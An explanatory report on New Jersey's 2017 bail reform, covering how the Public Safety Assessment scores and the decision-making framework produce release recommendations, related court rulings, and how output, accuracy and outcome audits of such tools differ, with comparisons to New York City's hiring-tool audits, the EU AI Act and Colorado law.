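# New Jersey's 2017 bail reform and what it shows about auditing risk scores by their outcomes

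## New Jersey's pretrial system before and after 2017

On 1 January 2017, New Jersey changed how its courts decide which defendants wait for trial in jail. Judges almost entirely stopped requiring money bail, and now consider how likely a defendant is to miss court or be charged again before the case ends. The state gives judges, and police at the time of arrest, a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which a formula computes from nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record. The changes are together called Criminal Justice Reform (CJR). The courts and outside researchers have since published figures on what happened to defendants, creating one of the longest public records of outcomes under a scoring system in daily use.

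### Bail and its two failures

Under a money bail system, a court sets a sum and the defendant puts up cash, property or a bond to be released. The court can keep it if the defendant does not return. Defendants who cannot pay are held in pretrial detention, which is time in jail between arrest and the end of the case, while the law still presumes them innocent.

Before 2017, a New Jersey judicial officer usually set bail right after the arrest, using a statewide schedule that gave a range of amounts for each charge. According to the Joint Committee on Criminal Justice (2014), a panel of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and officials, some defendants had to post the full amount in cash. Others could deposit 10 percent with the court or use a bail bondsman, whose insurance company was liable for the full amount.

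Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* that even a few days in jail can cost people a job or a home, and can push them to plead guilty to crimes they did not commit, because a plea may be the quickest way out. The Joint Committee cited a study of misdemeanor cases in New York City in which courts convicted 92 percent of the people who stayed in jail until their cases ended and 50 percent of those released earlier. Jail probably accounts for only part of that gap, since judges tend to hold people with longer records. But the Committee also reported that detained defendants plead guilty more often and receive harsher prison sentences even after researchers control for charge, prior record and community ties.

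The old system also gave judges no lawful way to refuse release to a defendant they thought dangerous. The state constitution guaranteed bail to everyone except some defendants in capital cases, and that exception covered no one after New Jersey abolished the death penalty in 2007. On the Committee's reading of the law, which the Attorney General disputed, judges also could not openly consider danger when setting the amount of bail. Some judges set very high bail for defendants they thought dangerous without stating the reason, but a defendant with enough money could pay it and leave.

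### One morning in October 2012

New Jersey changed its bail system in response to figures from a single count of people in jail. *New Jersey Jail Population Analysis* (VanNostrand, 2013), commissioned by the Drug Policy Alliance, examined the records of all 13,003 people held in the jails of 19 of the state's 21 counties at 4 a.m. on 3 October 2012. Nearly three-quarters were awaiting trial or sentencing. Of the total, 5,006 people (38.5 percent) were there only because they had not met the terms of their bail, and 1,547 (12 percent) could have left by paying $2,500 or less. About 800 of those 1,547 needed $500 or less.

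Later accounts have been unclear that the $2,500 is the amount a person had to pay. With a 10 percent option, the bail itself could be as high as $25,000, as Chief Justice Stuart Rabner pointed out in *Hobbs Lecture* (2020), so these were not all trivial cases. A one-day count is also more likely to include people with long stays, so the 12 percent is a share of the people in jail that day, not of everyone who passed through it.

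The same table shows that 1,471 of the 5,006 had bail above $100,000, almost as many as could have left jail by paying $2,500 or less. VanNostrand recorded bail amounts and not judges' motives, but one would expect such high amounts if courts were setting unaffordable bail to keep people in jail.

VanNostrand's study gives race only for the jail population as a whole, 71 percent of which was Black or Hispanic. The Joint Committee later used that figure as if it described poor defendants in particular. Because the study has no racial breakdown of the people held on bail, the figure cannot show how unequally money bail affected racial groups.

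### From the count to the law

Governor Chris Christie had already proposed in 2012 that judges be able to detain high-risk defendants, but the Legislature did not respond. According to Rabner, the jail study widened the discussion to include poor defendants who could not get out of jail as well as dangerous ones who could. In June 2013 the court system announced the Joint Committee. Rabner chaired it, and its more than thirty members came from all three branches of government and from outside government.

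Its report of March 2014 made 27 recommendations. The central ones were a move from a "resource-based" to a "risk-based" system, an objective risk assessment, supervision of people on release, and a constitutional amendment to permit detention. The Committee asked the state to treat these as one interdependent proposal, which reflected a bargain. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA, one side wanted to release people jailed for being poor, and law enforcement wanted the power to hold high-risk defendants without bail. Neither the Committee's proposal nor the law that followed abolished money bail.

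The Legislature passed that law in August 2014, and Christie signed it within days. Voters approved the amendment in November by 61.8 to 38.2 percent. The amendment, set out in the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 128*, replaced a clause that made all persons "bailable by sufficient sureties" with one that makes them "eligible for pretrial release". A court may deny release if no bail or conditions would reasonably assure the person's return to court, protect others, or prevent obstruction of the case. Both the amendment and the new release rules took effect on 1 January 2017.

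The courts needed the two years in between to prepare. A PSA draws on a criminal record that staff must find within hours, and they need digital fingerprints to do that. According to Rabner's figures, fewer than a quarter of the state's police departments were taking digital fingerprints in September 2016, and 94 percent were by January 2018.

### The five parts of the reform

Anderson and colleagues, who work at the research organization MDRC and whose evaluation Arnold Ventures funded, divide CJR into five parts.

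1. **Near-abolition of money bail.** A judge may order it only if nothing else will reasonably assure the defendant's appearance, and never to protect the public or to keep someone in jail. Judges ordered it for 44 defendants in 2017, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform Report to the Governor and the Legislature*.
2. **The risk tool.** The PSA comes with a decision-making framework (DMF), New Jersey's own rules for turning the PSA results and the current charges into a recommended release condition.
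3. **Detention motions.** A prosecutor can ask a judge to hold a defendant until trial with no option of paying. Without that motion the judge cannot order detention.
4. **Pretrial monitoring.** A new Pretrial Services Program keeps track of people on release. At the lightest level they get automated reminders of court dates; at the heaviest they stay at home and may wear an electronic monitor.
5. **Speedy-trial limits.** The state has 90 days to indict a jailed defendant and 180 more to start the trial. After that the court must release the person, unless it finds a serious risk and no unreasonable delay by the prosecutor. A further limit of two years applies if the prosecutor is still not ready for trial. The clocks stop for motions, competency examinations and other listed delays.

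The Joint Committee had wanted deadlines for released defendants as well, with cases dismissed if the deadlines were missed, but the law sets deadlines only for people in jail.

Only one of the five parts, the PSA, is a score, and all five started statewide on the same day. A fall in the jail population after January 2017 is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the PSA.

### One case, from arrest to detention hearing

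Suppose the police arrest a woman for theft on an indictable charge, New Jersey's equivalent of a felony. (Lesser charges are called disorderly persons offenses.)

For most charges, the arresting officer first decides whether to issue a complaint-summons, which gives the defendant a court date and releases her, or seek a complaint-warrant, which sends her to jail until a first hearing. A summons requires no risk score or approval. About seven in ten defendants in 2017 received a summons, and the new release rules never applied to them. An officer who wants a warrant, or is unsure, takes the defendant's fingerprints and generates a preliminary PSA from New Jersey records.

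Under the Attorney General's guidelines, officers use PSA scores to help decide whether to pursue a warrant or issue a summons. The PSA has two scales, one for missed court dates and one for new charges, each running from 1 to 6. At the start of 2017, a 4 on either scale was enough for an officer to pursue a warrant. In May, the Attorney General lowered the threshold to 3 and added the PSA's separate flag for violence as a criterion. Under the guidelines, a woman with a score of 3 was therefore a summons case in April but a possible warrant case in June.

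If the officer asks for a warrant, a judicial officer reviews the complaint and the preliminary score, usually on a screen. The matter ends if there is no probable cause. Otherwise, the judicial officer chooses between a warrant and a summons, though charges such as murder require a warrant. Under the old system, bail was set at this point, and a defendant with cash could go home from the police station without entering the jail. Now every defendant with a warrant goes to jail, if only for a day or two.

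A 48-hour clock starts when she arrives. Pretrial Services staff check her record, add convictions from other states, and run the corrected score through the DMF, which produces one of three recommendations: release on her own recognizance (a promise to return, with no reporting duties), release at one of four levels of monitoring, or no release. At the first appearance, where a public defender represents her, the judge reads the scores and the recommendation into the record. This hearing used to take place an average of 5.7 days after booking and consisted of little more than a reading of the charges.

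If the prosecutor files no detention motion, the judge must release the defendant, even when the recommendation is "no release". The judge must consider the assessment but need not follow it, and must choose the least restrictive conditions that are sufficient. A judge who departs from the recommendation must explain why in the release document.

If the prosecutor does file a detention motion, she stays in jail until the hearing. For a theft charge, the prosecutor must believe there is a serious risk that she will flee, endanger someone or obstruct the case. For a disorderly persons offense, the prosecutor can file only in domestic violence cases. The hearing is due within three working days, but adjournments are common, and court officials told the MDRC team that it usually comes about a week after the first appearance. She has a lawyer and may testify and cross-examine any witnesses who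 appear. A Superior Court judge can detain her only on clear and convincing evidence that no bail or conditions would be enough. On a murder charge, or one that carries a possible life sentence, the presumption is for detention rather than release, and the defendant has to rebut it.

The detention hearing is the last stage at which the judge can consider the recommendation. The judge "shall" consider it at the release stage but only "may" do so at the detention hearing, along with the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and the danger she might pose. If the judge detains her, the judge must give written reasons in the order, and she can appeal.

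### What the law demands of the tool, and of the reports

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014) leaves the choice of instrument to the Administrative Director of the Courts and does not name the PSA. The instrument must be objective, standardized, and based on empirical data and factors relevant to missed court dates and danger to the community. It must also gather information on each defendant's race, ethnicity, gender and finances. Under the Act, recommendations for pretrial release "shall not be discriminatory" on grounds of race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status.

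The Act does not define "discriminatory", specify a statistical test, or set a schedule for rechecking the tool once it is in use. Its rule against discriminatory recommendations could mean that people with the same record and charge get the same recommendation, or that Black and white defendants get favorable recommendations at the same rate. Where the groups' records differ, a tool can meet the first standard and fail the second. The rule also covers only the recommendation, not the judge's order or the number of days a person then spends in jail.

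The Legislature has since set some recommendations itself. An amendment, which the court system implemented through *Directive #08-22*, requires Pretrial Services to recommend against release for specified gun charges.

Each year the Administrative Director must report to the Governor, the leaders of both houses of the legislature and a review commission on the "development and administration" of the Pretrial Services Program. The commission has 17 members, including prosecutors, the Public Defender and the heads of the state's NAACP and ACLU. It must review that report, study the law and other states' programs, and recommend legislation. Neither the director's duty nor the commission's specifically requires figures on missed court dates, new charges, time in jail or racial disparities.

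The courts went further than the 2014 Act required. The Judiciary's report for 2017 counted warrants, detention motions and release decisions, and tracked the jail population. In 2023 a reconvened Joint Committee analyzed CJR's performance, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Joint Committee Formed by Supreme Court Releases Recommendations for Improving Criminal Justice* (2023). Arnold Ventures paid for MDRC's evaluation. Because the Act spelled out none of this, a state that copied it word for word would get the risk tool without any guarantee of the outcome data.

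## How the Public Safety Assessment produces a score and a recommendation

Pretrial Services staff generated 54,633 PSAs in 2024, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. The PSA is a points table with public weights, so anyone with the defendants' records could have calculated the scores by hand. The weights do not update automatically as new cases are scored. Most of New Jersey's changes since 2017 have been to the DMF, which turns the points into a recommendation, and to how much weight judges may give that recommendation, rather than to the points themselves.

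### Nine facts and their weights

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, built the PSA with criminal justice researchers. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), they analyzed 1.5 million cases from about 300 U.S. jurisdictions. They kept the nine factors that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss court, face a new charge, or face a new violent charge. Race, ethnicity and geography are not among the nine. Glenn Grant, then acting head of the state's court administration, reported in *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* that New Jersey first validated the tool for its own use in 2015.

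The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool. They match the foundation's 2016 weights, with New Jersey's terms replacing "misdemeanor" and "felony".

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New criminal activity | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
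| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge was already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior disorderly persons conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior indictable conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
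| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Most points possible | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The violence flag goes up at 4 points. The other two totals convert to scores from 1 to 6:

| Score | Failure-to-appear points | New-criminal-activity points |
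|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

A pending charge adds more points than any other factor on the new-criminal-activity scale. Most of the conviction items are yes-or-no questions, so a tenth shoplifting conviction adds no points beyond the first. Convictions count no matter how old they are. One past event can add points on several items. For example, a single violent indictable conviction with a prison sentence adds 4 points for new criminal activity, which is enough by itself for a score of 3.

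The formula does not use jobs, family ties, addresses or the strength of the evidence. The current charge counts only toward the violence flag, and only if it is violent. Two people with the same age and record therefore get the same two scores whether police arrested them for shoplifting or for drug trafficking.

The scores rank defendants by risk but are not probabilities. A defendant who scores 4 belongs to a group whose members, in past data, missed court or faced new charges more often than people who scored 3. New Jersey's own reviews have found that these rates rise with the scores. A 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2, and it can't be used to tell which of the people who score 4 will miss court. The guide calls its second scale "new criminal arrest", which describes the data more accurately than New Jersey's older label, "new criminal activity".

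### One defendant, recalculated

In this example, the woman arrested for theft in the previous section is 23. She was already on release for an earlier shoplifting charge, has one disorderly persons conviction with no jail sentence, and missed one court date last year.

For failure to appear, she gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and these 4 points convert to a score of 4. For new criminal activity, she gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and these 5 points also convert to a score of 4. She gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction toward the violence flag, which is too few to trigger it.

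Each row of the next table changes one fact and keeps the rest.

| Change | Failure to appear | New criminal activity | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points, score 4 | 5 points, score 4 | 2 points, no |
| She is 22 | 4 points, score 4 | 7 points, score 5 | 2 points, no |
| She missed court three years ago, not last year | 3 points, score 4 | 4 points, score 3 | 2 points, no |
| She missed two dates last year | 6 points, score 5 | 6 points, score 4 | 2 points, no |
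| The new charge is aggravated assault | 4 points, score 4 | 5 points, score 4 | 4 points, yes |

An arrest the day before her 23rd birthday would raise her score on one scale by a full step. The older missed court date takes a point off her total on both scales, but because of the cutoffs, only one of her scores falls.

*PSA Requirements* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) forbids staff to calculate real scores by hand, to avoid human error. Software can add correctly and still start from a wrong fact, as happened to Jonathan Mercedes of Camden. *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (Rabner, 2018) recounts that police arrested him in August 2017 on charges from a shooting the month before, then found heroin in the car. Staff prepared one PSA for each set of charges. The shooting PSA gave him scores of 4 and 4. The drug PSA gave him 5 and 6 because it counted the shooting as a pending charge.

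The shooting charge did not qualify as a pending charge. Under New Jersey's definition, the charge has to be pending while the defendant is on some form of pretrial release, and the police had not arrested Mercedes for the shooting before that day. Going by the points table, the mistake raised him from 4 points to 5 on one scale and from 6 to 9 on the other. Rabner suggested that the error may have come from a complaint that gave the arrest date as 8 August instead of 4 August. The trial judge found the error by asking what the score was based on.

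### From scores to a recommendation

The PSA does not specify how to respond to a given score, such as a 4. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes this as a local policy, set by each place that adopts the tool. New Jersey's policy is the Decision Making Framework (DMF), which the state Supreme Court approved after consulting the courts' administrative office and Marie VanNostrand, who had carried out the 2012 jail count.

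The DMF's four monitoring levels differ mainly in how often defendants have contact with staff. Everyone on release, even on recognizance, faces continuing checks for new charges. Level 1 adds a monthly phone call, and level 2 adds a monthly meeting to that. At level 3, defendants have contact about once a week, alternating between calls and meetings. Level 4 keeps that schedule and permits home detention or electronic monitoring. A defendant who follows the rules can later move to a lower level, although the New Jersey Judiciary's *Directive #01-26* (2026) does not allow a move from level 1 to release on recognizance.

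The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. After calculating the PSA, staff work through the rest in this order:

1. For murder, any charge that could bring life in prison, and certain gun crimes, they recommend no release, whatever the scores.
2. They do the same for a 6 on either scale, or for a violence flag together with a violent current charge.
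3. They do the same for a further list of charges, including manslaughter, sexual assault, first-degree robbery, carjacking and escape.
4. They do the same if the defendant already had two separate arrests whose charges were still pending.
5. For everyone left, they look up the two scores in a grid that gives a release level.
6. They raise that level by one for other crimes under the No Early Release Act, which makes people serve at least 85 percent of a sentence, and by one more for certain other weapons charges.
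7. If the law does not permit detention for the charge, as with most disorderly persons offenses, they lower any recommendation above level 3 to level 3.

The woman who scored 4 on both scales is at level 2. She would be at level 3 if she were 22 or had missed two court dates last year. With the older missed court date, she would be at level 1. If the charge were aggravated assault, the flag would lead to a recommendation against release, even though both her scores would be the same.

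The grid does not weight the two scales equally. For defendants who score 3, 4 or 5 on new criminal activity, whether they score 2, 3 or 4 on failure to appear does not change the recommended level of monitoring. In these cases it depends only on the predicted chance of a new charge, even though missed court dates are the older reason for setting bail.

The charge can determine the recommendation regardless of the scores. Hassan Travis, whose appeal the court heard together with the Mercedes case, had no convictions, no pending charges and no missed court dates. He received the lowest possible scores, 1 and 1. But prosecutors had charged him with first-degree robbery over an incident in Newark in which someone took $25 from a man and fired at him three times. Because of that charge, staff recommended no release, and a judge detained him.

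An auditor who looked only at PSA scores would have put Travis in the safest group in the state. The score was not necessarily wrong. It estimates how often people with his age and record miss court or face new charges, and later events can show whether that estimate is accurate. The DMF's recommendation, however, depends mainly on the charges and on "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate", according to a Judiciary statement that Rabner quotes. Data can inform the choice of how much risk to tolerate but cannot settle it, so even a perfect audit of the PSA's accuracy would leave the DMF unexamined.

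### What judges do with it

The judge makes the decision, and judges set both stricter and looser conditions than recommended. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2017) described several examples in a letter to the courts that April. In one burglary case, staff recommended reporting twice a month, and the judge ordered home supervision with an electronic monitor. In a robbery case, they recommended weekly reporting, but the judge required only a phone call every other week.

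In a 2026 reply to questions from the legislature, the New Jersey Judiciary counted 146 gun charges on complaint-warrants between July 2024 and June 2025 that bring an automatic recommendation against release. Of these, 74, or about half, were against defendants whom judges detained. The count is rough, because one person can have several charges and the courts did not know how often prosecutors had filed a detention motion. Even so, it suggests that a "no release" recommendation does not necessarily mean jail.

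In its question, the legislature described a 2022 amendment as requiring Pretrial Services to "deny release" to people accused of certain gun crimes. The Judiciary answered that Pretrial Services only makes recommendations.

A recommendation can still affect a case before a judge reads it. In the letter, the Attorney General described three gun cases in which prosecutors never filed a detention motion, and blamed the low scores and recommendations for release, calling them "significant practical obstacles". In one case, police stopped a car in Paterson and found a loaded handgun on a man who scored 1 and 1. He was released on his own recognizance. The Attorney General was arguing for stricter rules, chose cases that supported them, and did not report whether any of the defendants later missed court or faced new charges. The letter is therefore better evidence of how prosecutors responded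 to the tool than of whether its scores were wrong.

### Changes to the recommendation and its weight

The courts began revising the DMF within weeks. At first, the strictest recommendation read "release not recommended or if released, maximum conditions", which a judge could read as two equally recommended options. According to the appellate opinion *State v. C.W.* (New Jersey Judiciary, 2017), the courts had not intended that reading. A memorandum of 2 March 2017 replaced the wording with a plain recommendation against release.

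In its April letter, the Attorney General's office asked for automatic "no release" recommendations for more gun crimes, for dangerous flight from the police by car, and for anyone arrested while on pretrial release, probation or parole. The New Jersey Judiciary granted part of the first request in May, when it announced that 13 weapons offenses would bring a recommendation against release. The automatic lists in the 2024 version still don't include flight by car, and the automatic rule applies to a defendant on pretrial release only if they have two earlier pending arrests.

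In *State v. Mercedes*, decided together with Travis's appeal on 1 May 2018, the Supreme Court considered the legal force of a recommendation. The law presumes detention only for murder and charges that carry a possible life sentence. But a court rule let judges treat any recommendation against release as prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side answers it. Travis argued that the rule amounted to a presumption of detention for robbery, which the legislature had never passed. Prosecutors replied that the rule was optional and that they routinely brought other evidence.

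The court largely agreed with Travis about the rule but did not decide whether the judge had been wrong to detain him. By then he had pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge, and Rabner called the detention ruling a close call. The court held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the law presumes detention for that charge. It also removed the prima facie language from the rule. Prosecutors had asked to keep it for recommendations based on high scores, but the court refused because a rule with two standards would invite mistakes. Judges may still rely heavily on a recommendation.

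People already in jail could ask for a new hearing only if the judge had relied solely on a charge-based recommendation. Grant (2018), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, set out the procedure four weeks later. The condition probably excluded most of those in jail. Travis would not have met it, because his judge had listed five other reasons.

Justice Barry Albin joined the ruling but pointed out that it did not change the DMF. Staff would still recommend against release for robbery, even though the law presumes release for that charge, and a judge who followed the law's presumption would have to explain why. Albin hoped that the courts would reconsider the framework. The lists of charges have since grown longer.

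In June 2022, the legislature restored some of the weight that the court had taken from the recommendation. The same amendment requires staff to recommend against release for specified gun charges under the Graves Act, which sets mandatory prison terms for many gun offenses. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, explains that a judge who finds probable cause for one of these crimes may treat the recommendation as prima facie evidence. No other recommendation has that status. The amendment did not change the presumption of release or the prosecutor's burden of proof.

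Travis's combination of charges, first-degree robbery and a handgun offense, now falls under this rule. A judge today could give the recommendation in his case the same prima facie weight that the court objected to in 2018. The Paterson man's case would change much less, because the legislature left handgun possession without a permit off the automatic list. His charges and scores put him at level 1 under the 2024 framework, which means a monthly phone call.

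Later amendments have been narrower. A 2023 law removed the presumption of release for people accused of stealing a car, or receiving a stolen one, within 90 days of an arrest or conviction for the same kind of offense. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Administrative Directive #24-23* (2023) instructs prosecutors to alert the judge in such cases, but it does not change the DMF. In November 2024, after the legislature created two new burglary offenses, the courts added both to the DMF. It now recommends against release for any home invasion burglary charge, but for residential burglary it does so automatically only if there is also a gun charge. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) also made a complaint-warrant the presumed choice for both offenses.

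Under the most recent law, in effect since 12 January 2026, a prosecutor in a gun case can ask the court to delay the 48-hour release decision by up to seven days while a laboratory tests the weapon, according to Blee (2026) in *Notice to the Bar*. Even a defendant with very low scores can therefore spend a week in jail before a judge acts on the recommendation.

In 2026, the legislature asked the New Jersey Judiciary how well each of these amendments had worked. The Judiciary replied that it knew of no metrics that would measure this and that it does not track release and detention by the specific offense charged.

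## Auditing outputs, accuracy and outcomes

New Jersey's courts have each defendant's scores and know who later missed a hearing. An auditor can use those records to examine the scores themselves or to check how well they predicted what defendants later did. To find out whether a score or a rule change affected outcomes, the auditor also needs an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### Three kinds of audit

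An output audit examines only the scores or recommendations, such as how they differ across groups. An accuracy audit, also called validation, checks whether the scores match later events. An outcome audit examines how officials' use of a score affected people, by comparing what happened to them with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

| Audit | Data it needs | A question it can answer |
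|---|---|---|
| Output | Scores or recommendations, and each person's race or sex | Do Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants? |
| Accuracy | Scores, and later events for the same people | Do people who score 5 miss court more often than people who score 2? |
| Outcome | Later events and time in jail for everyone arrested, plus a comparison group | Do fewer people miss court, or sit in jail, because judges have the score? |

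An outcome audit has to estimate a counterfactual, because a defendant can't go through the same first appearance both with a score and without one. The best way to do this is to choose at random which cases get a score. Without random assignment, an auditor can compare similar counties or periods, but then has to argue that nothing else important differed between them. In New Jersey, simply comparing 2016 with 2017 would audit all five parts of CJR together, not the PSA alone.

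### Why later arrests are not enough

Accuracy audits and outcome audits are easy to confuse because both use records of new charges and missed court dates. But an accuracy audit only measures how well the score sorts people, and can't show how using the score affected them. Accuracy can even improve while outcomes get worse, or the reverse.

Suppose that, without any intervention, 40 percent of people who score 5 miss a court date, compared with 10 percent of people who score 1. The court then starts calling everyone who scores 5 each week, and their rate falls to 15 percent. An auditor checking accuracy would now compare 15 percent with 10 percent and might conclude that the score barely separates the two groups, because the court used the score to decide whom to call and the calls narrowed the gap. An auditor checking outcomes would attribute the drop of 25 percentage points to the score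 and the calls together.

A harmful use of a score can make it look more accurate. If judges hold people who score a 5 for a week before releasing them, some may lose a job or a home and miss court as a result, so the prediction comes true partly because the judges acted on it.

Accuracy audits also lack data on how detained people would have behaved if released. A person in jail can't skip court, so nobody learns whether their score was right. Hassan Travis scored 1 and 1, but a judge detained him, so his case can't confirm or refute those scores. Researchers call this problem selective labels. It is worst where judges follow the score most closely. If they detained everyone with a 6, there would be no record of how such people behave on release.

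An outcome audit avoids part of the problem by counting everyone arrested, including those in jail. It then has to measure time in jail along with missed court dates, because otherwise a court could get a perfect result by detaining everybody.

### New York City's output audits for hiring tools

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023 (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, 2023).

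The audit uses two numbers for each group. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants who advance in the hiring process. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

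Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The law also does not require employers to compare the tool's results with their hiring before they used it. If recruiters reading the same 200 applications would have advanced 50 men and 25 women, the tool has raised the women's ratio from 0.5 to 0.8. If they would have advanced 50 men and 48 women, the tool has lowered it from 0.96 to 0.8. The employer would post the same audit either way. The audit also does not measure whether the 90 people who advanced could do the job, or whether any of the 110 others could have done it better.

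Selection rates are a borderline case of an output, because the City of New York counts candidates picked for an interview "after use of" a tool, so a recruiter's own choices can affect the figure. An audit of selection rates is still not an outcome audit, because it has no comparison and measures nothing after the employer's decision.

For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can miss differences between groups at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

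Small groups and missing data can also make impact ratios unreliable, even in the city's own sample audit. Of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women in it, 7 advance, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more success would raise the ratio to about 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group's ratio if the group makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The sample also excludes 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, but if 22 of those 250 were Black applicants who did not advance, and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8. The rule requires the auditor to state how many people are missing, but not to calculate how they could change the ratios.

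### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of them above 0.8. These ratios are weak evidence about employers in general, because the employers who post audits may be the ones with good ratios.

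Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although more than 98 percent use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record. They also found that missing demographic data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

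A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether the rule covers their tool, and outsiders usually can't check.

The city has not checked very well either. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services firm. The same article reports two complaints in two years. That low number is weak evidence that employers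 comply because, as a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) points out, applicants often don't know when an AI tool has screened them.

Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller faulted the city's reviews of the bias audits. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Those changes could lead to more audits and more reliable ones, but the audits would still be output audits.

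### What Europe and Colorado require

The European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's law, because its monitoring duty continues after a system is in use. Article 72, in the Act's *Chapter IX*, applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many hiring tools. The provider, which is the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed, must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

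This is closer to a continuing accuracy audit than to an outcome audit. A provider may well find harm to people in the data, but Article 72 does not require an estimate of what would have happened without the system. The duty also falls on the provider, while the organization using the system often holds the relevant records. Under the same rule in New Jersey, the duty would presumably fall on the foundation that built the PSA, while the courts would hold the data on who returned to court. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement.

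These duties have little practical force as of December 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A public agency's existing risk score could therefore go unmonitored under the Act for more than three more years. The Commission also no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, which was due in February 2026. It has until September 2027 to publish guidance instead.

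Colorado has moved away from assessing systems as a whole. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

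The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives rights to individuals. A company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then ask the company to correct false personal data, though not the score itself, and to have a person reconsider the decision where "commercially reasonable".

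People can use rights like these to catch the kind of error that raised Jonathan Mercedes's scores. The rights would not have helped him, because the law covers areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits, and does not name courts or bail. They also apply to only one person's file at a time. The law does not require a company to compare results across groups or to follow what happens to people after a decision. In the law, an "adverse outcome" is the decision itself, such as a refused loan. Starting in 2028, the Attorney General must report each year on enforcement, but the reports count cases filed and warnings given and do not measure effects on the public.

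### The same scores under two rules

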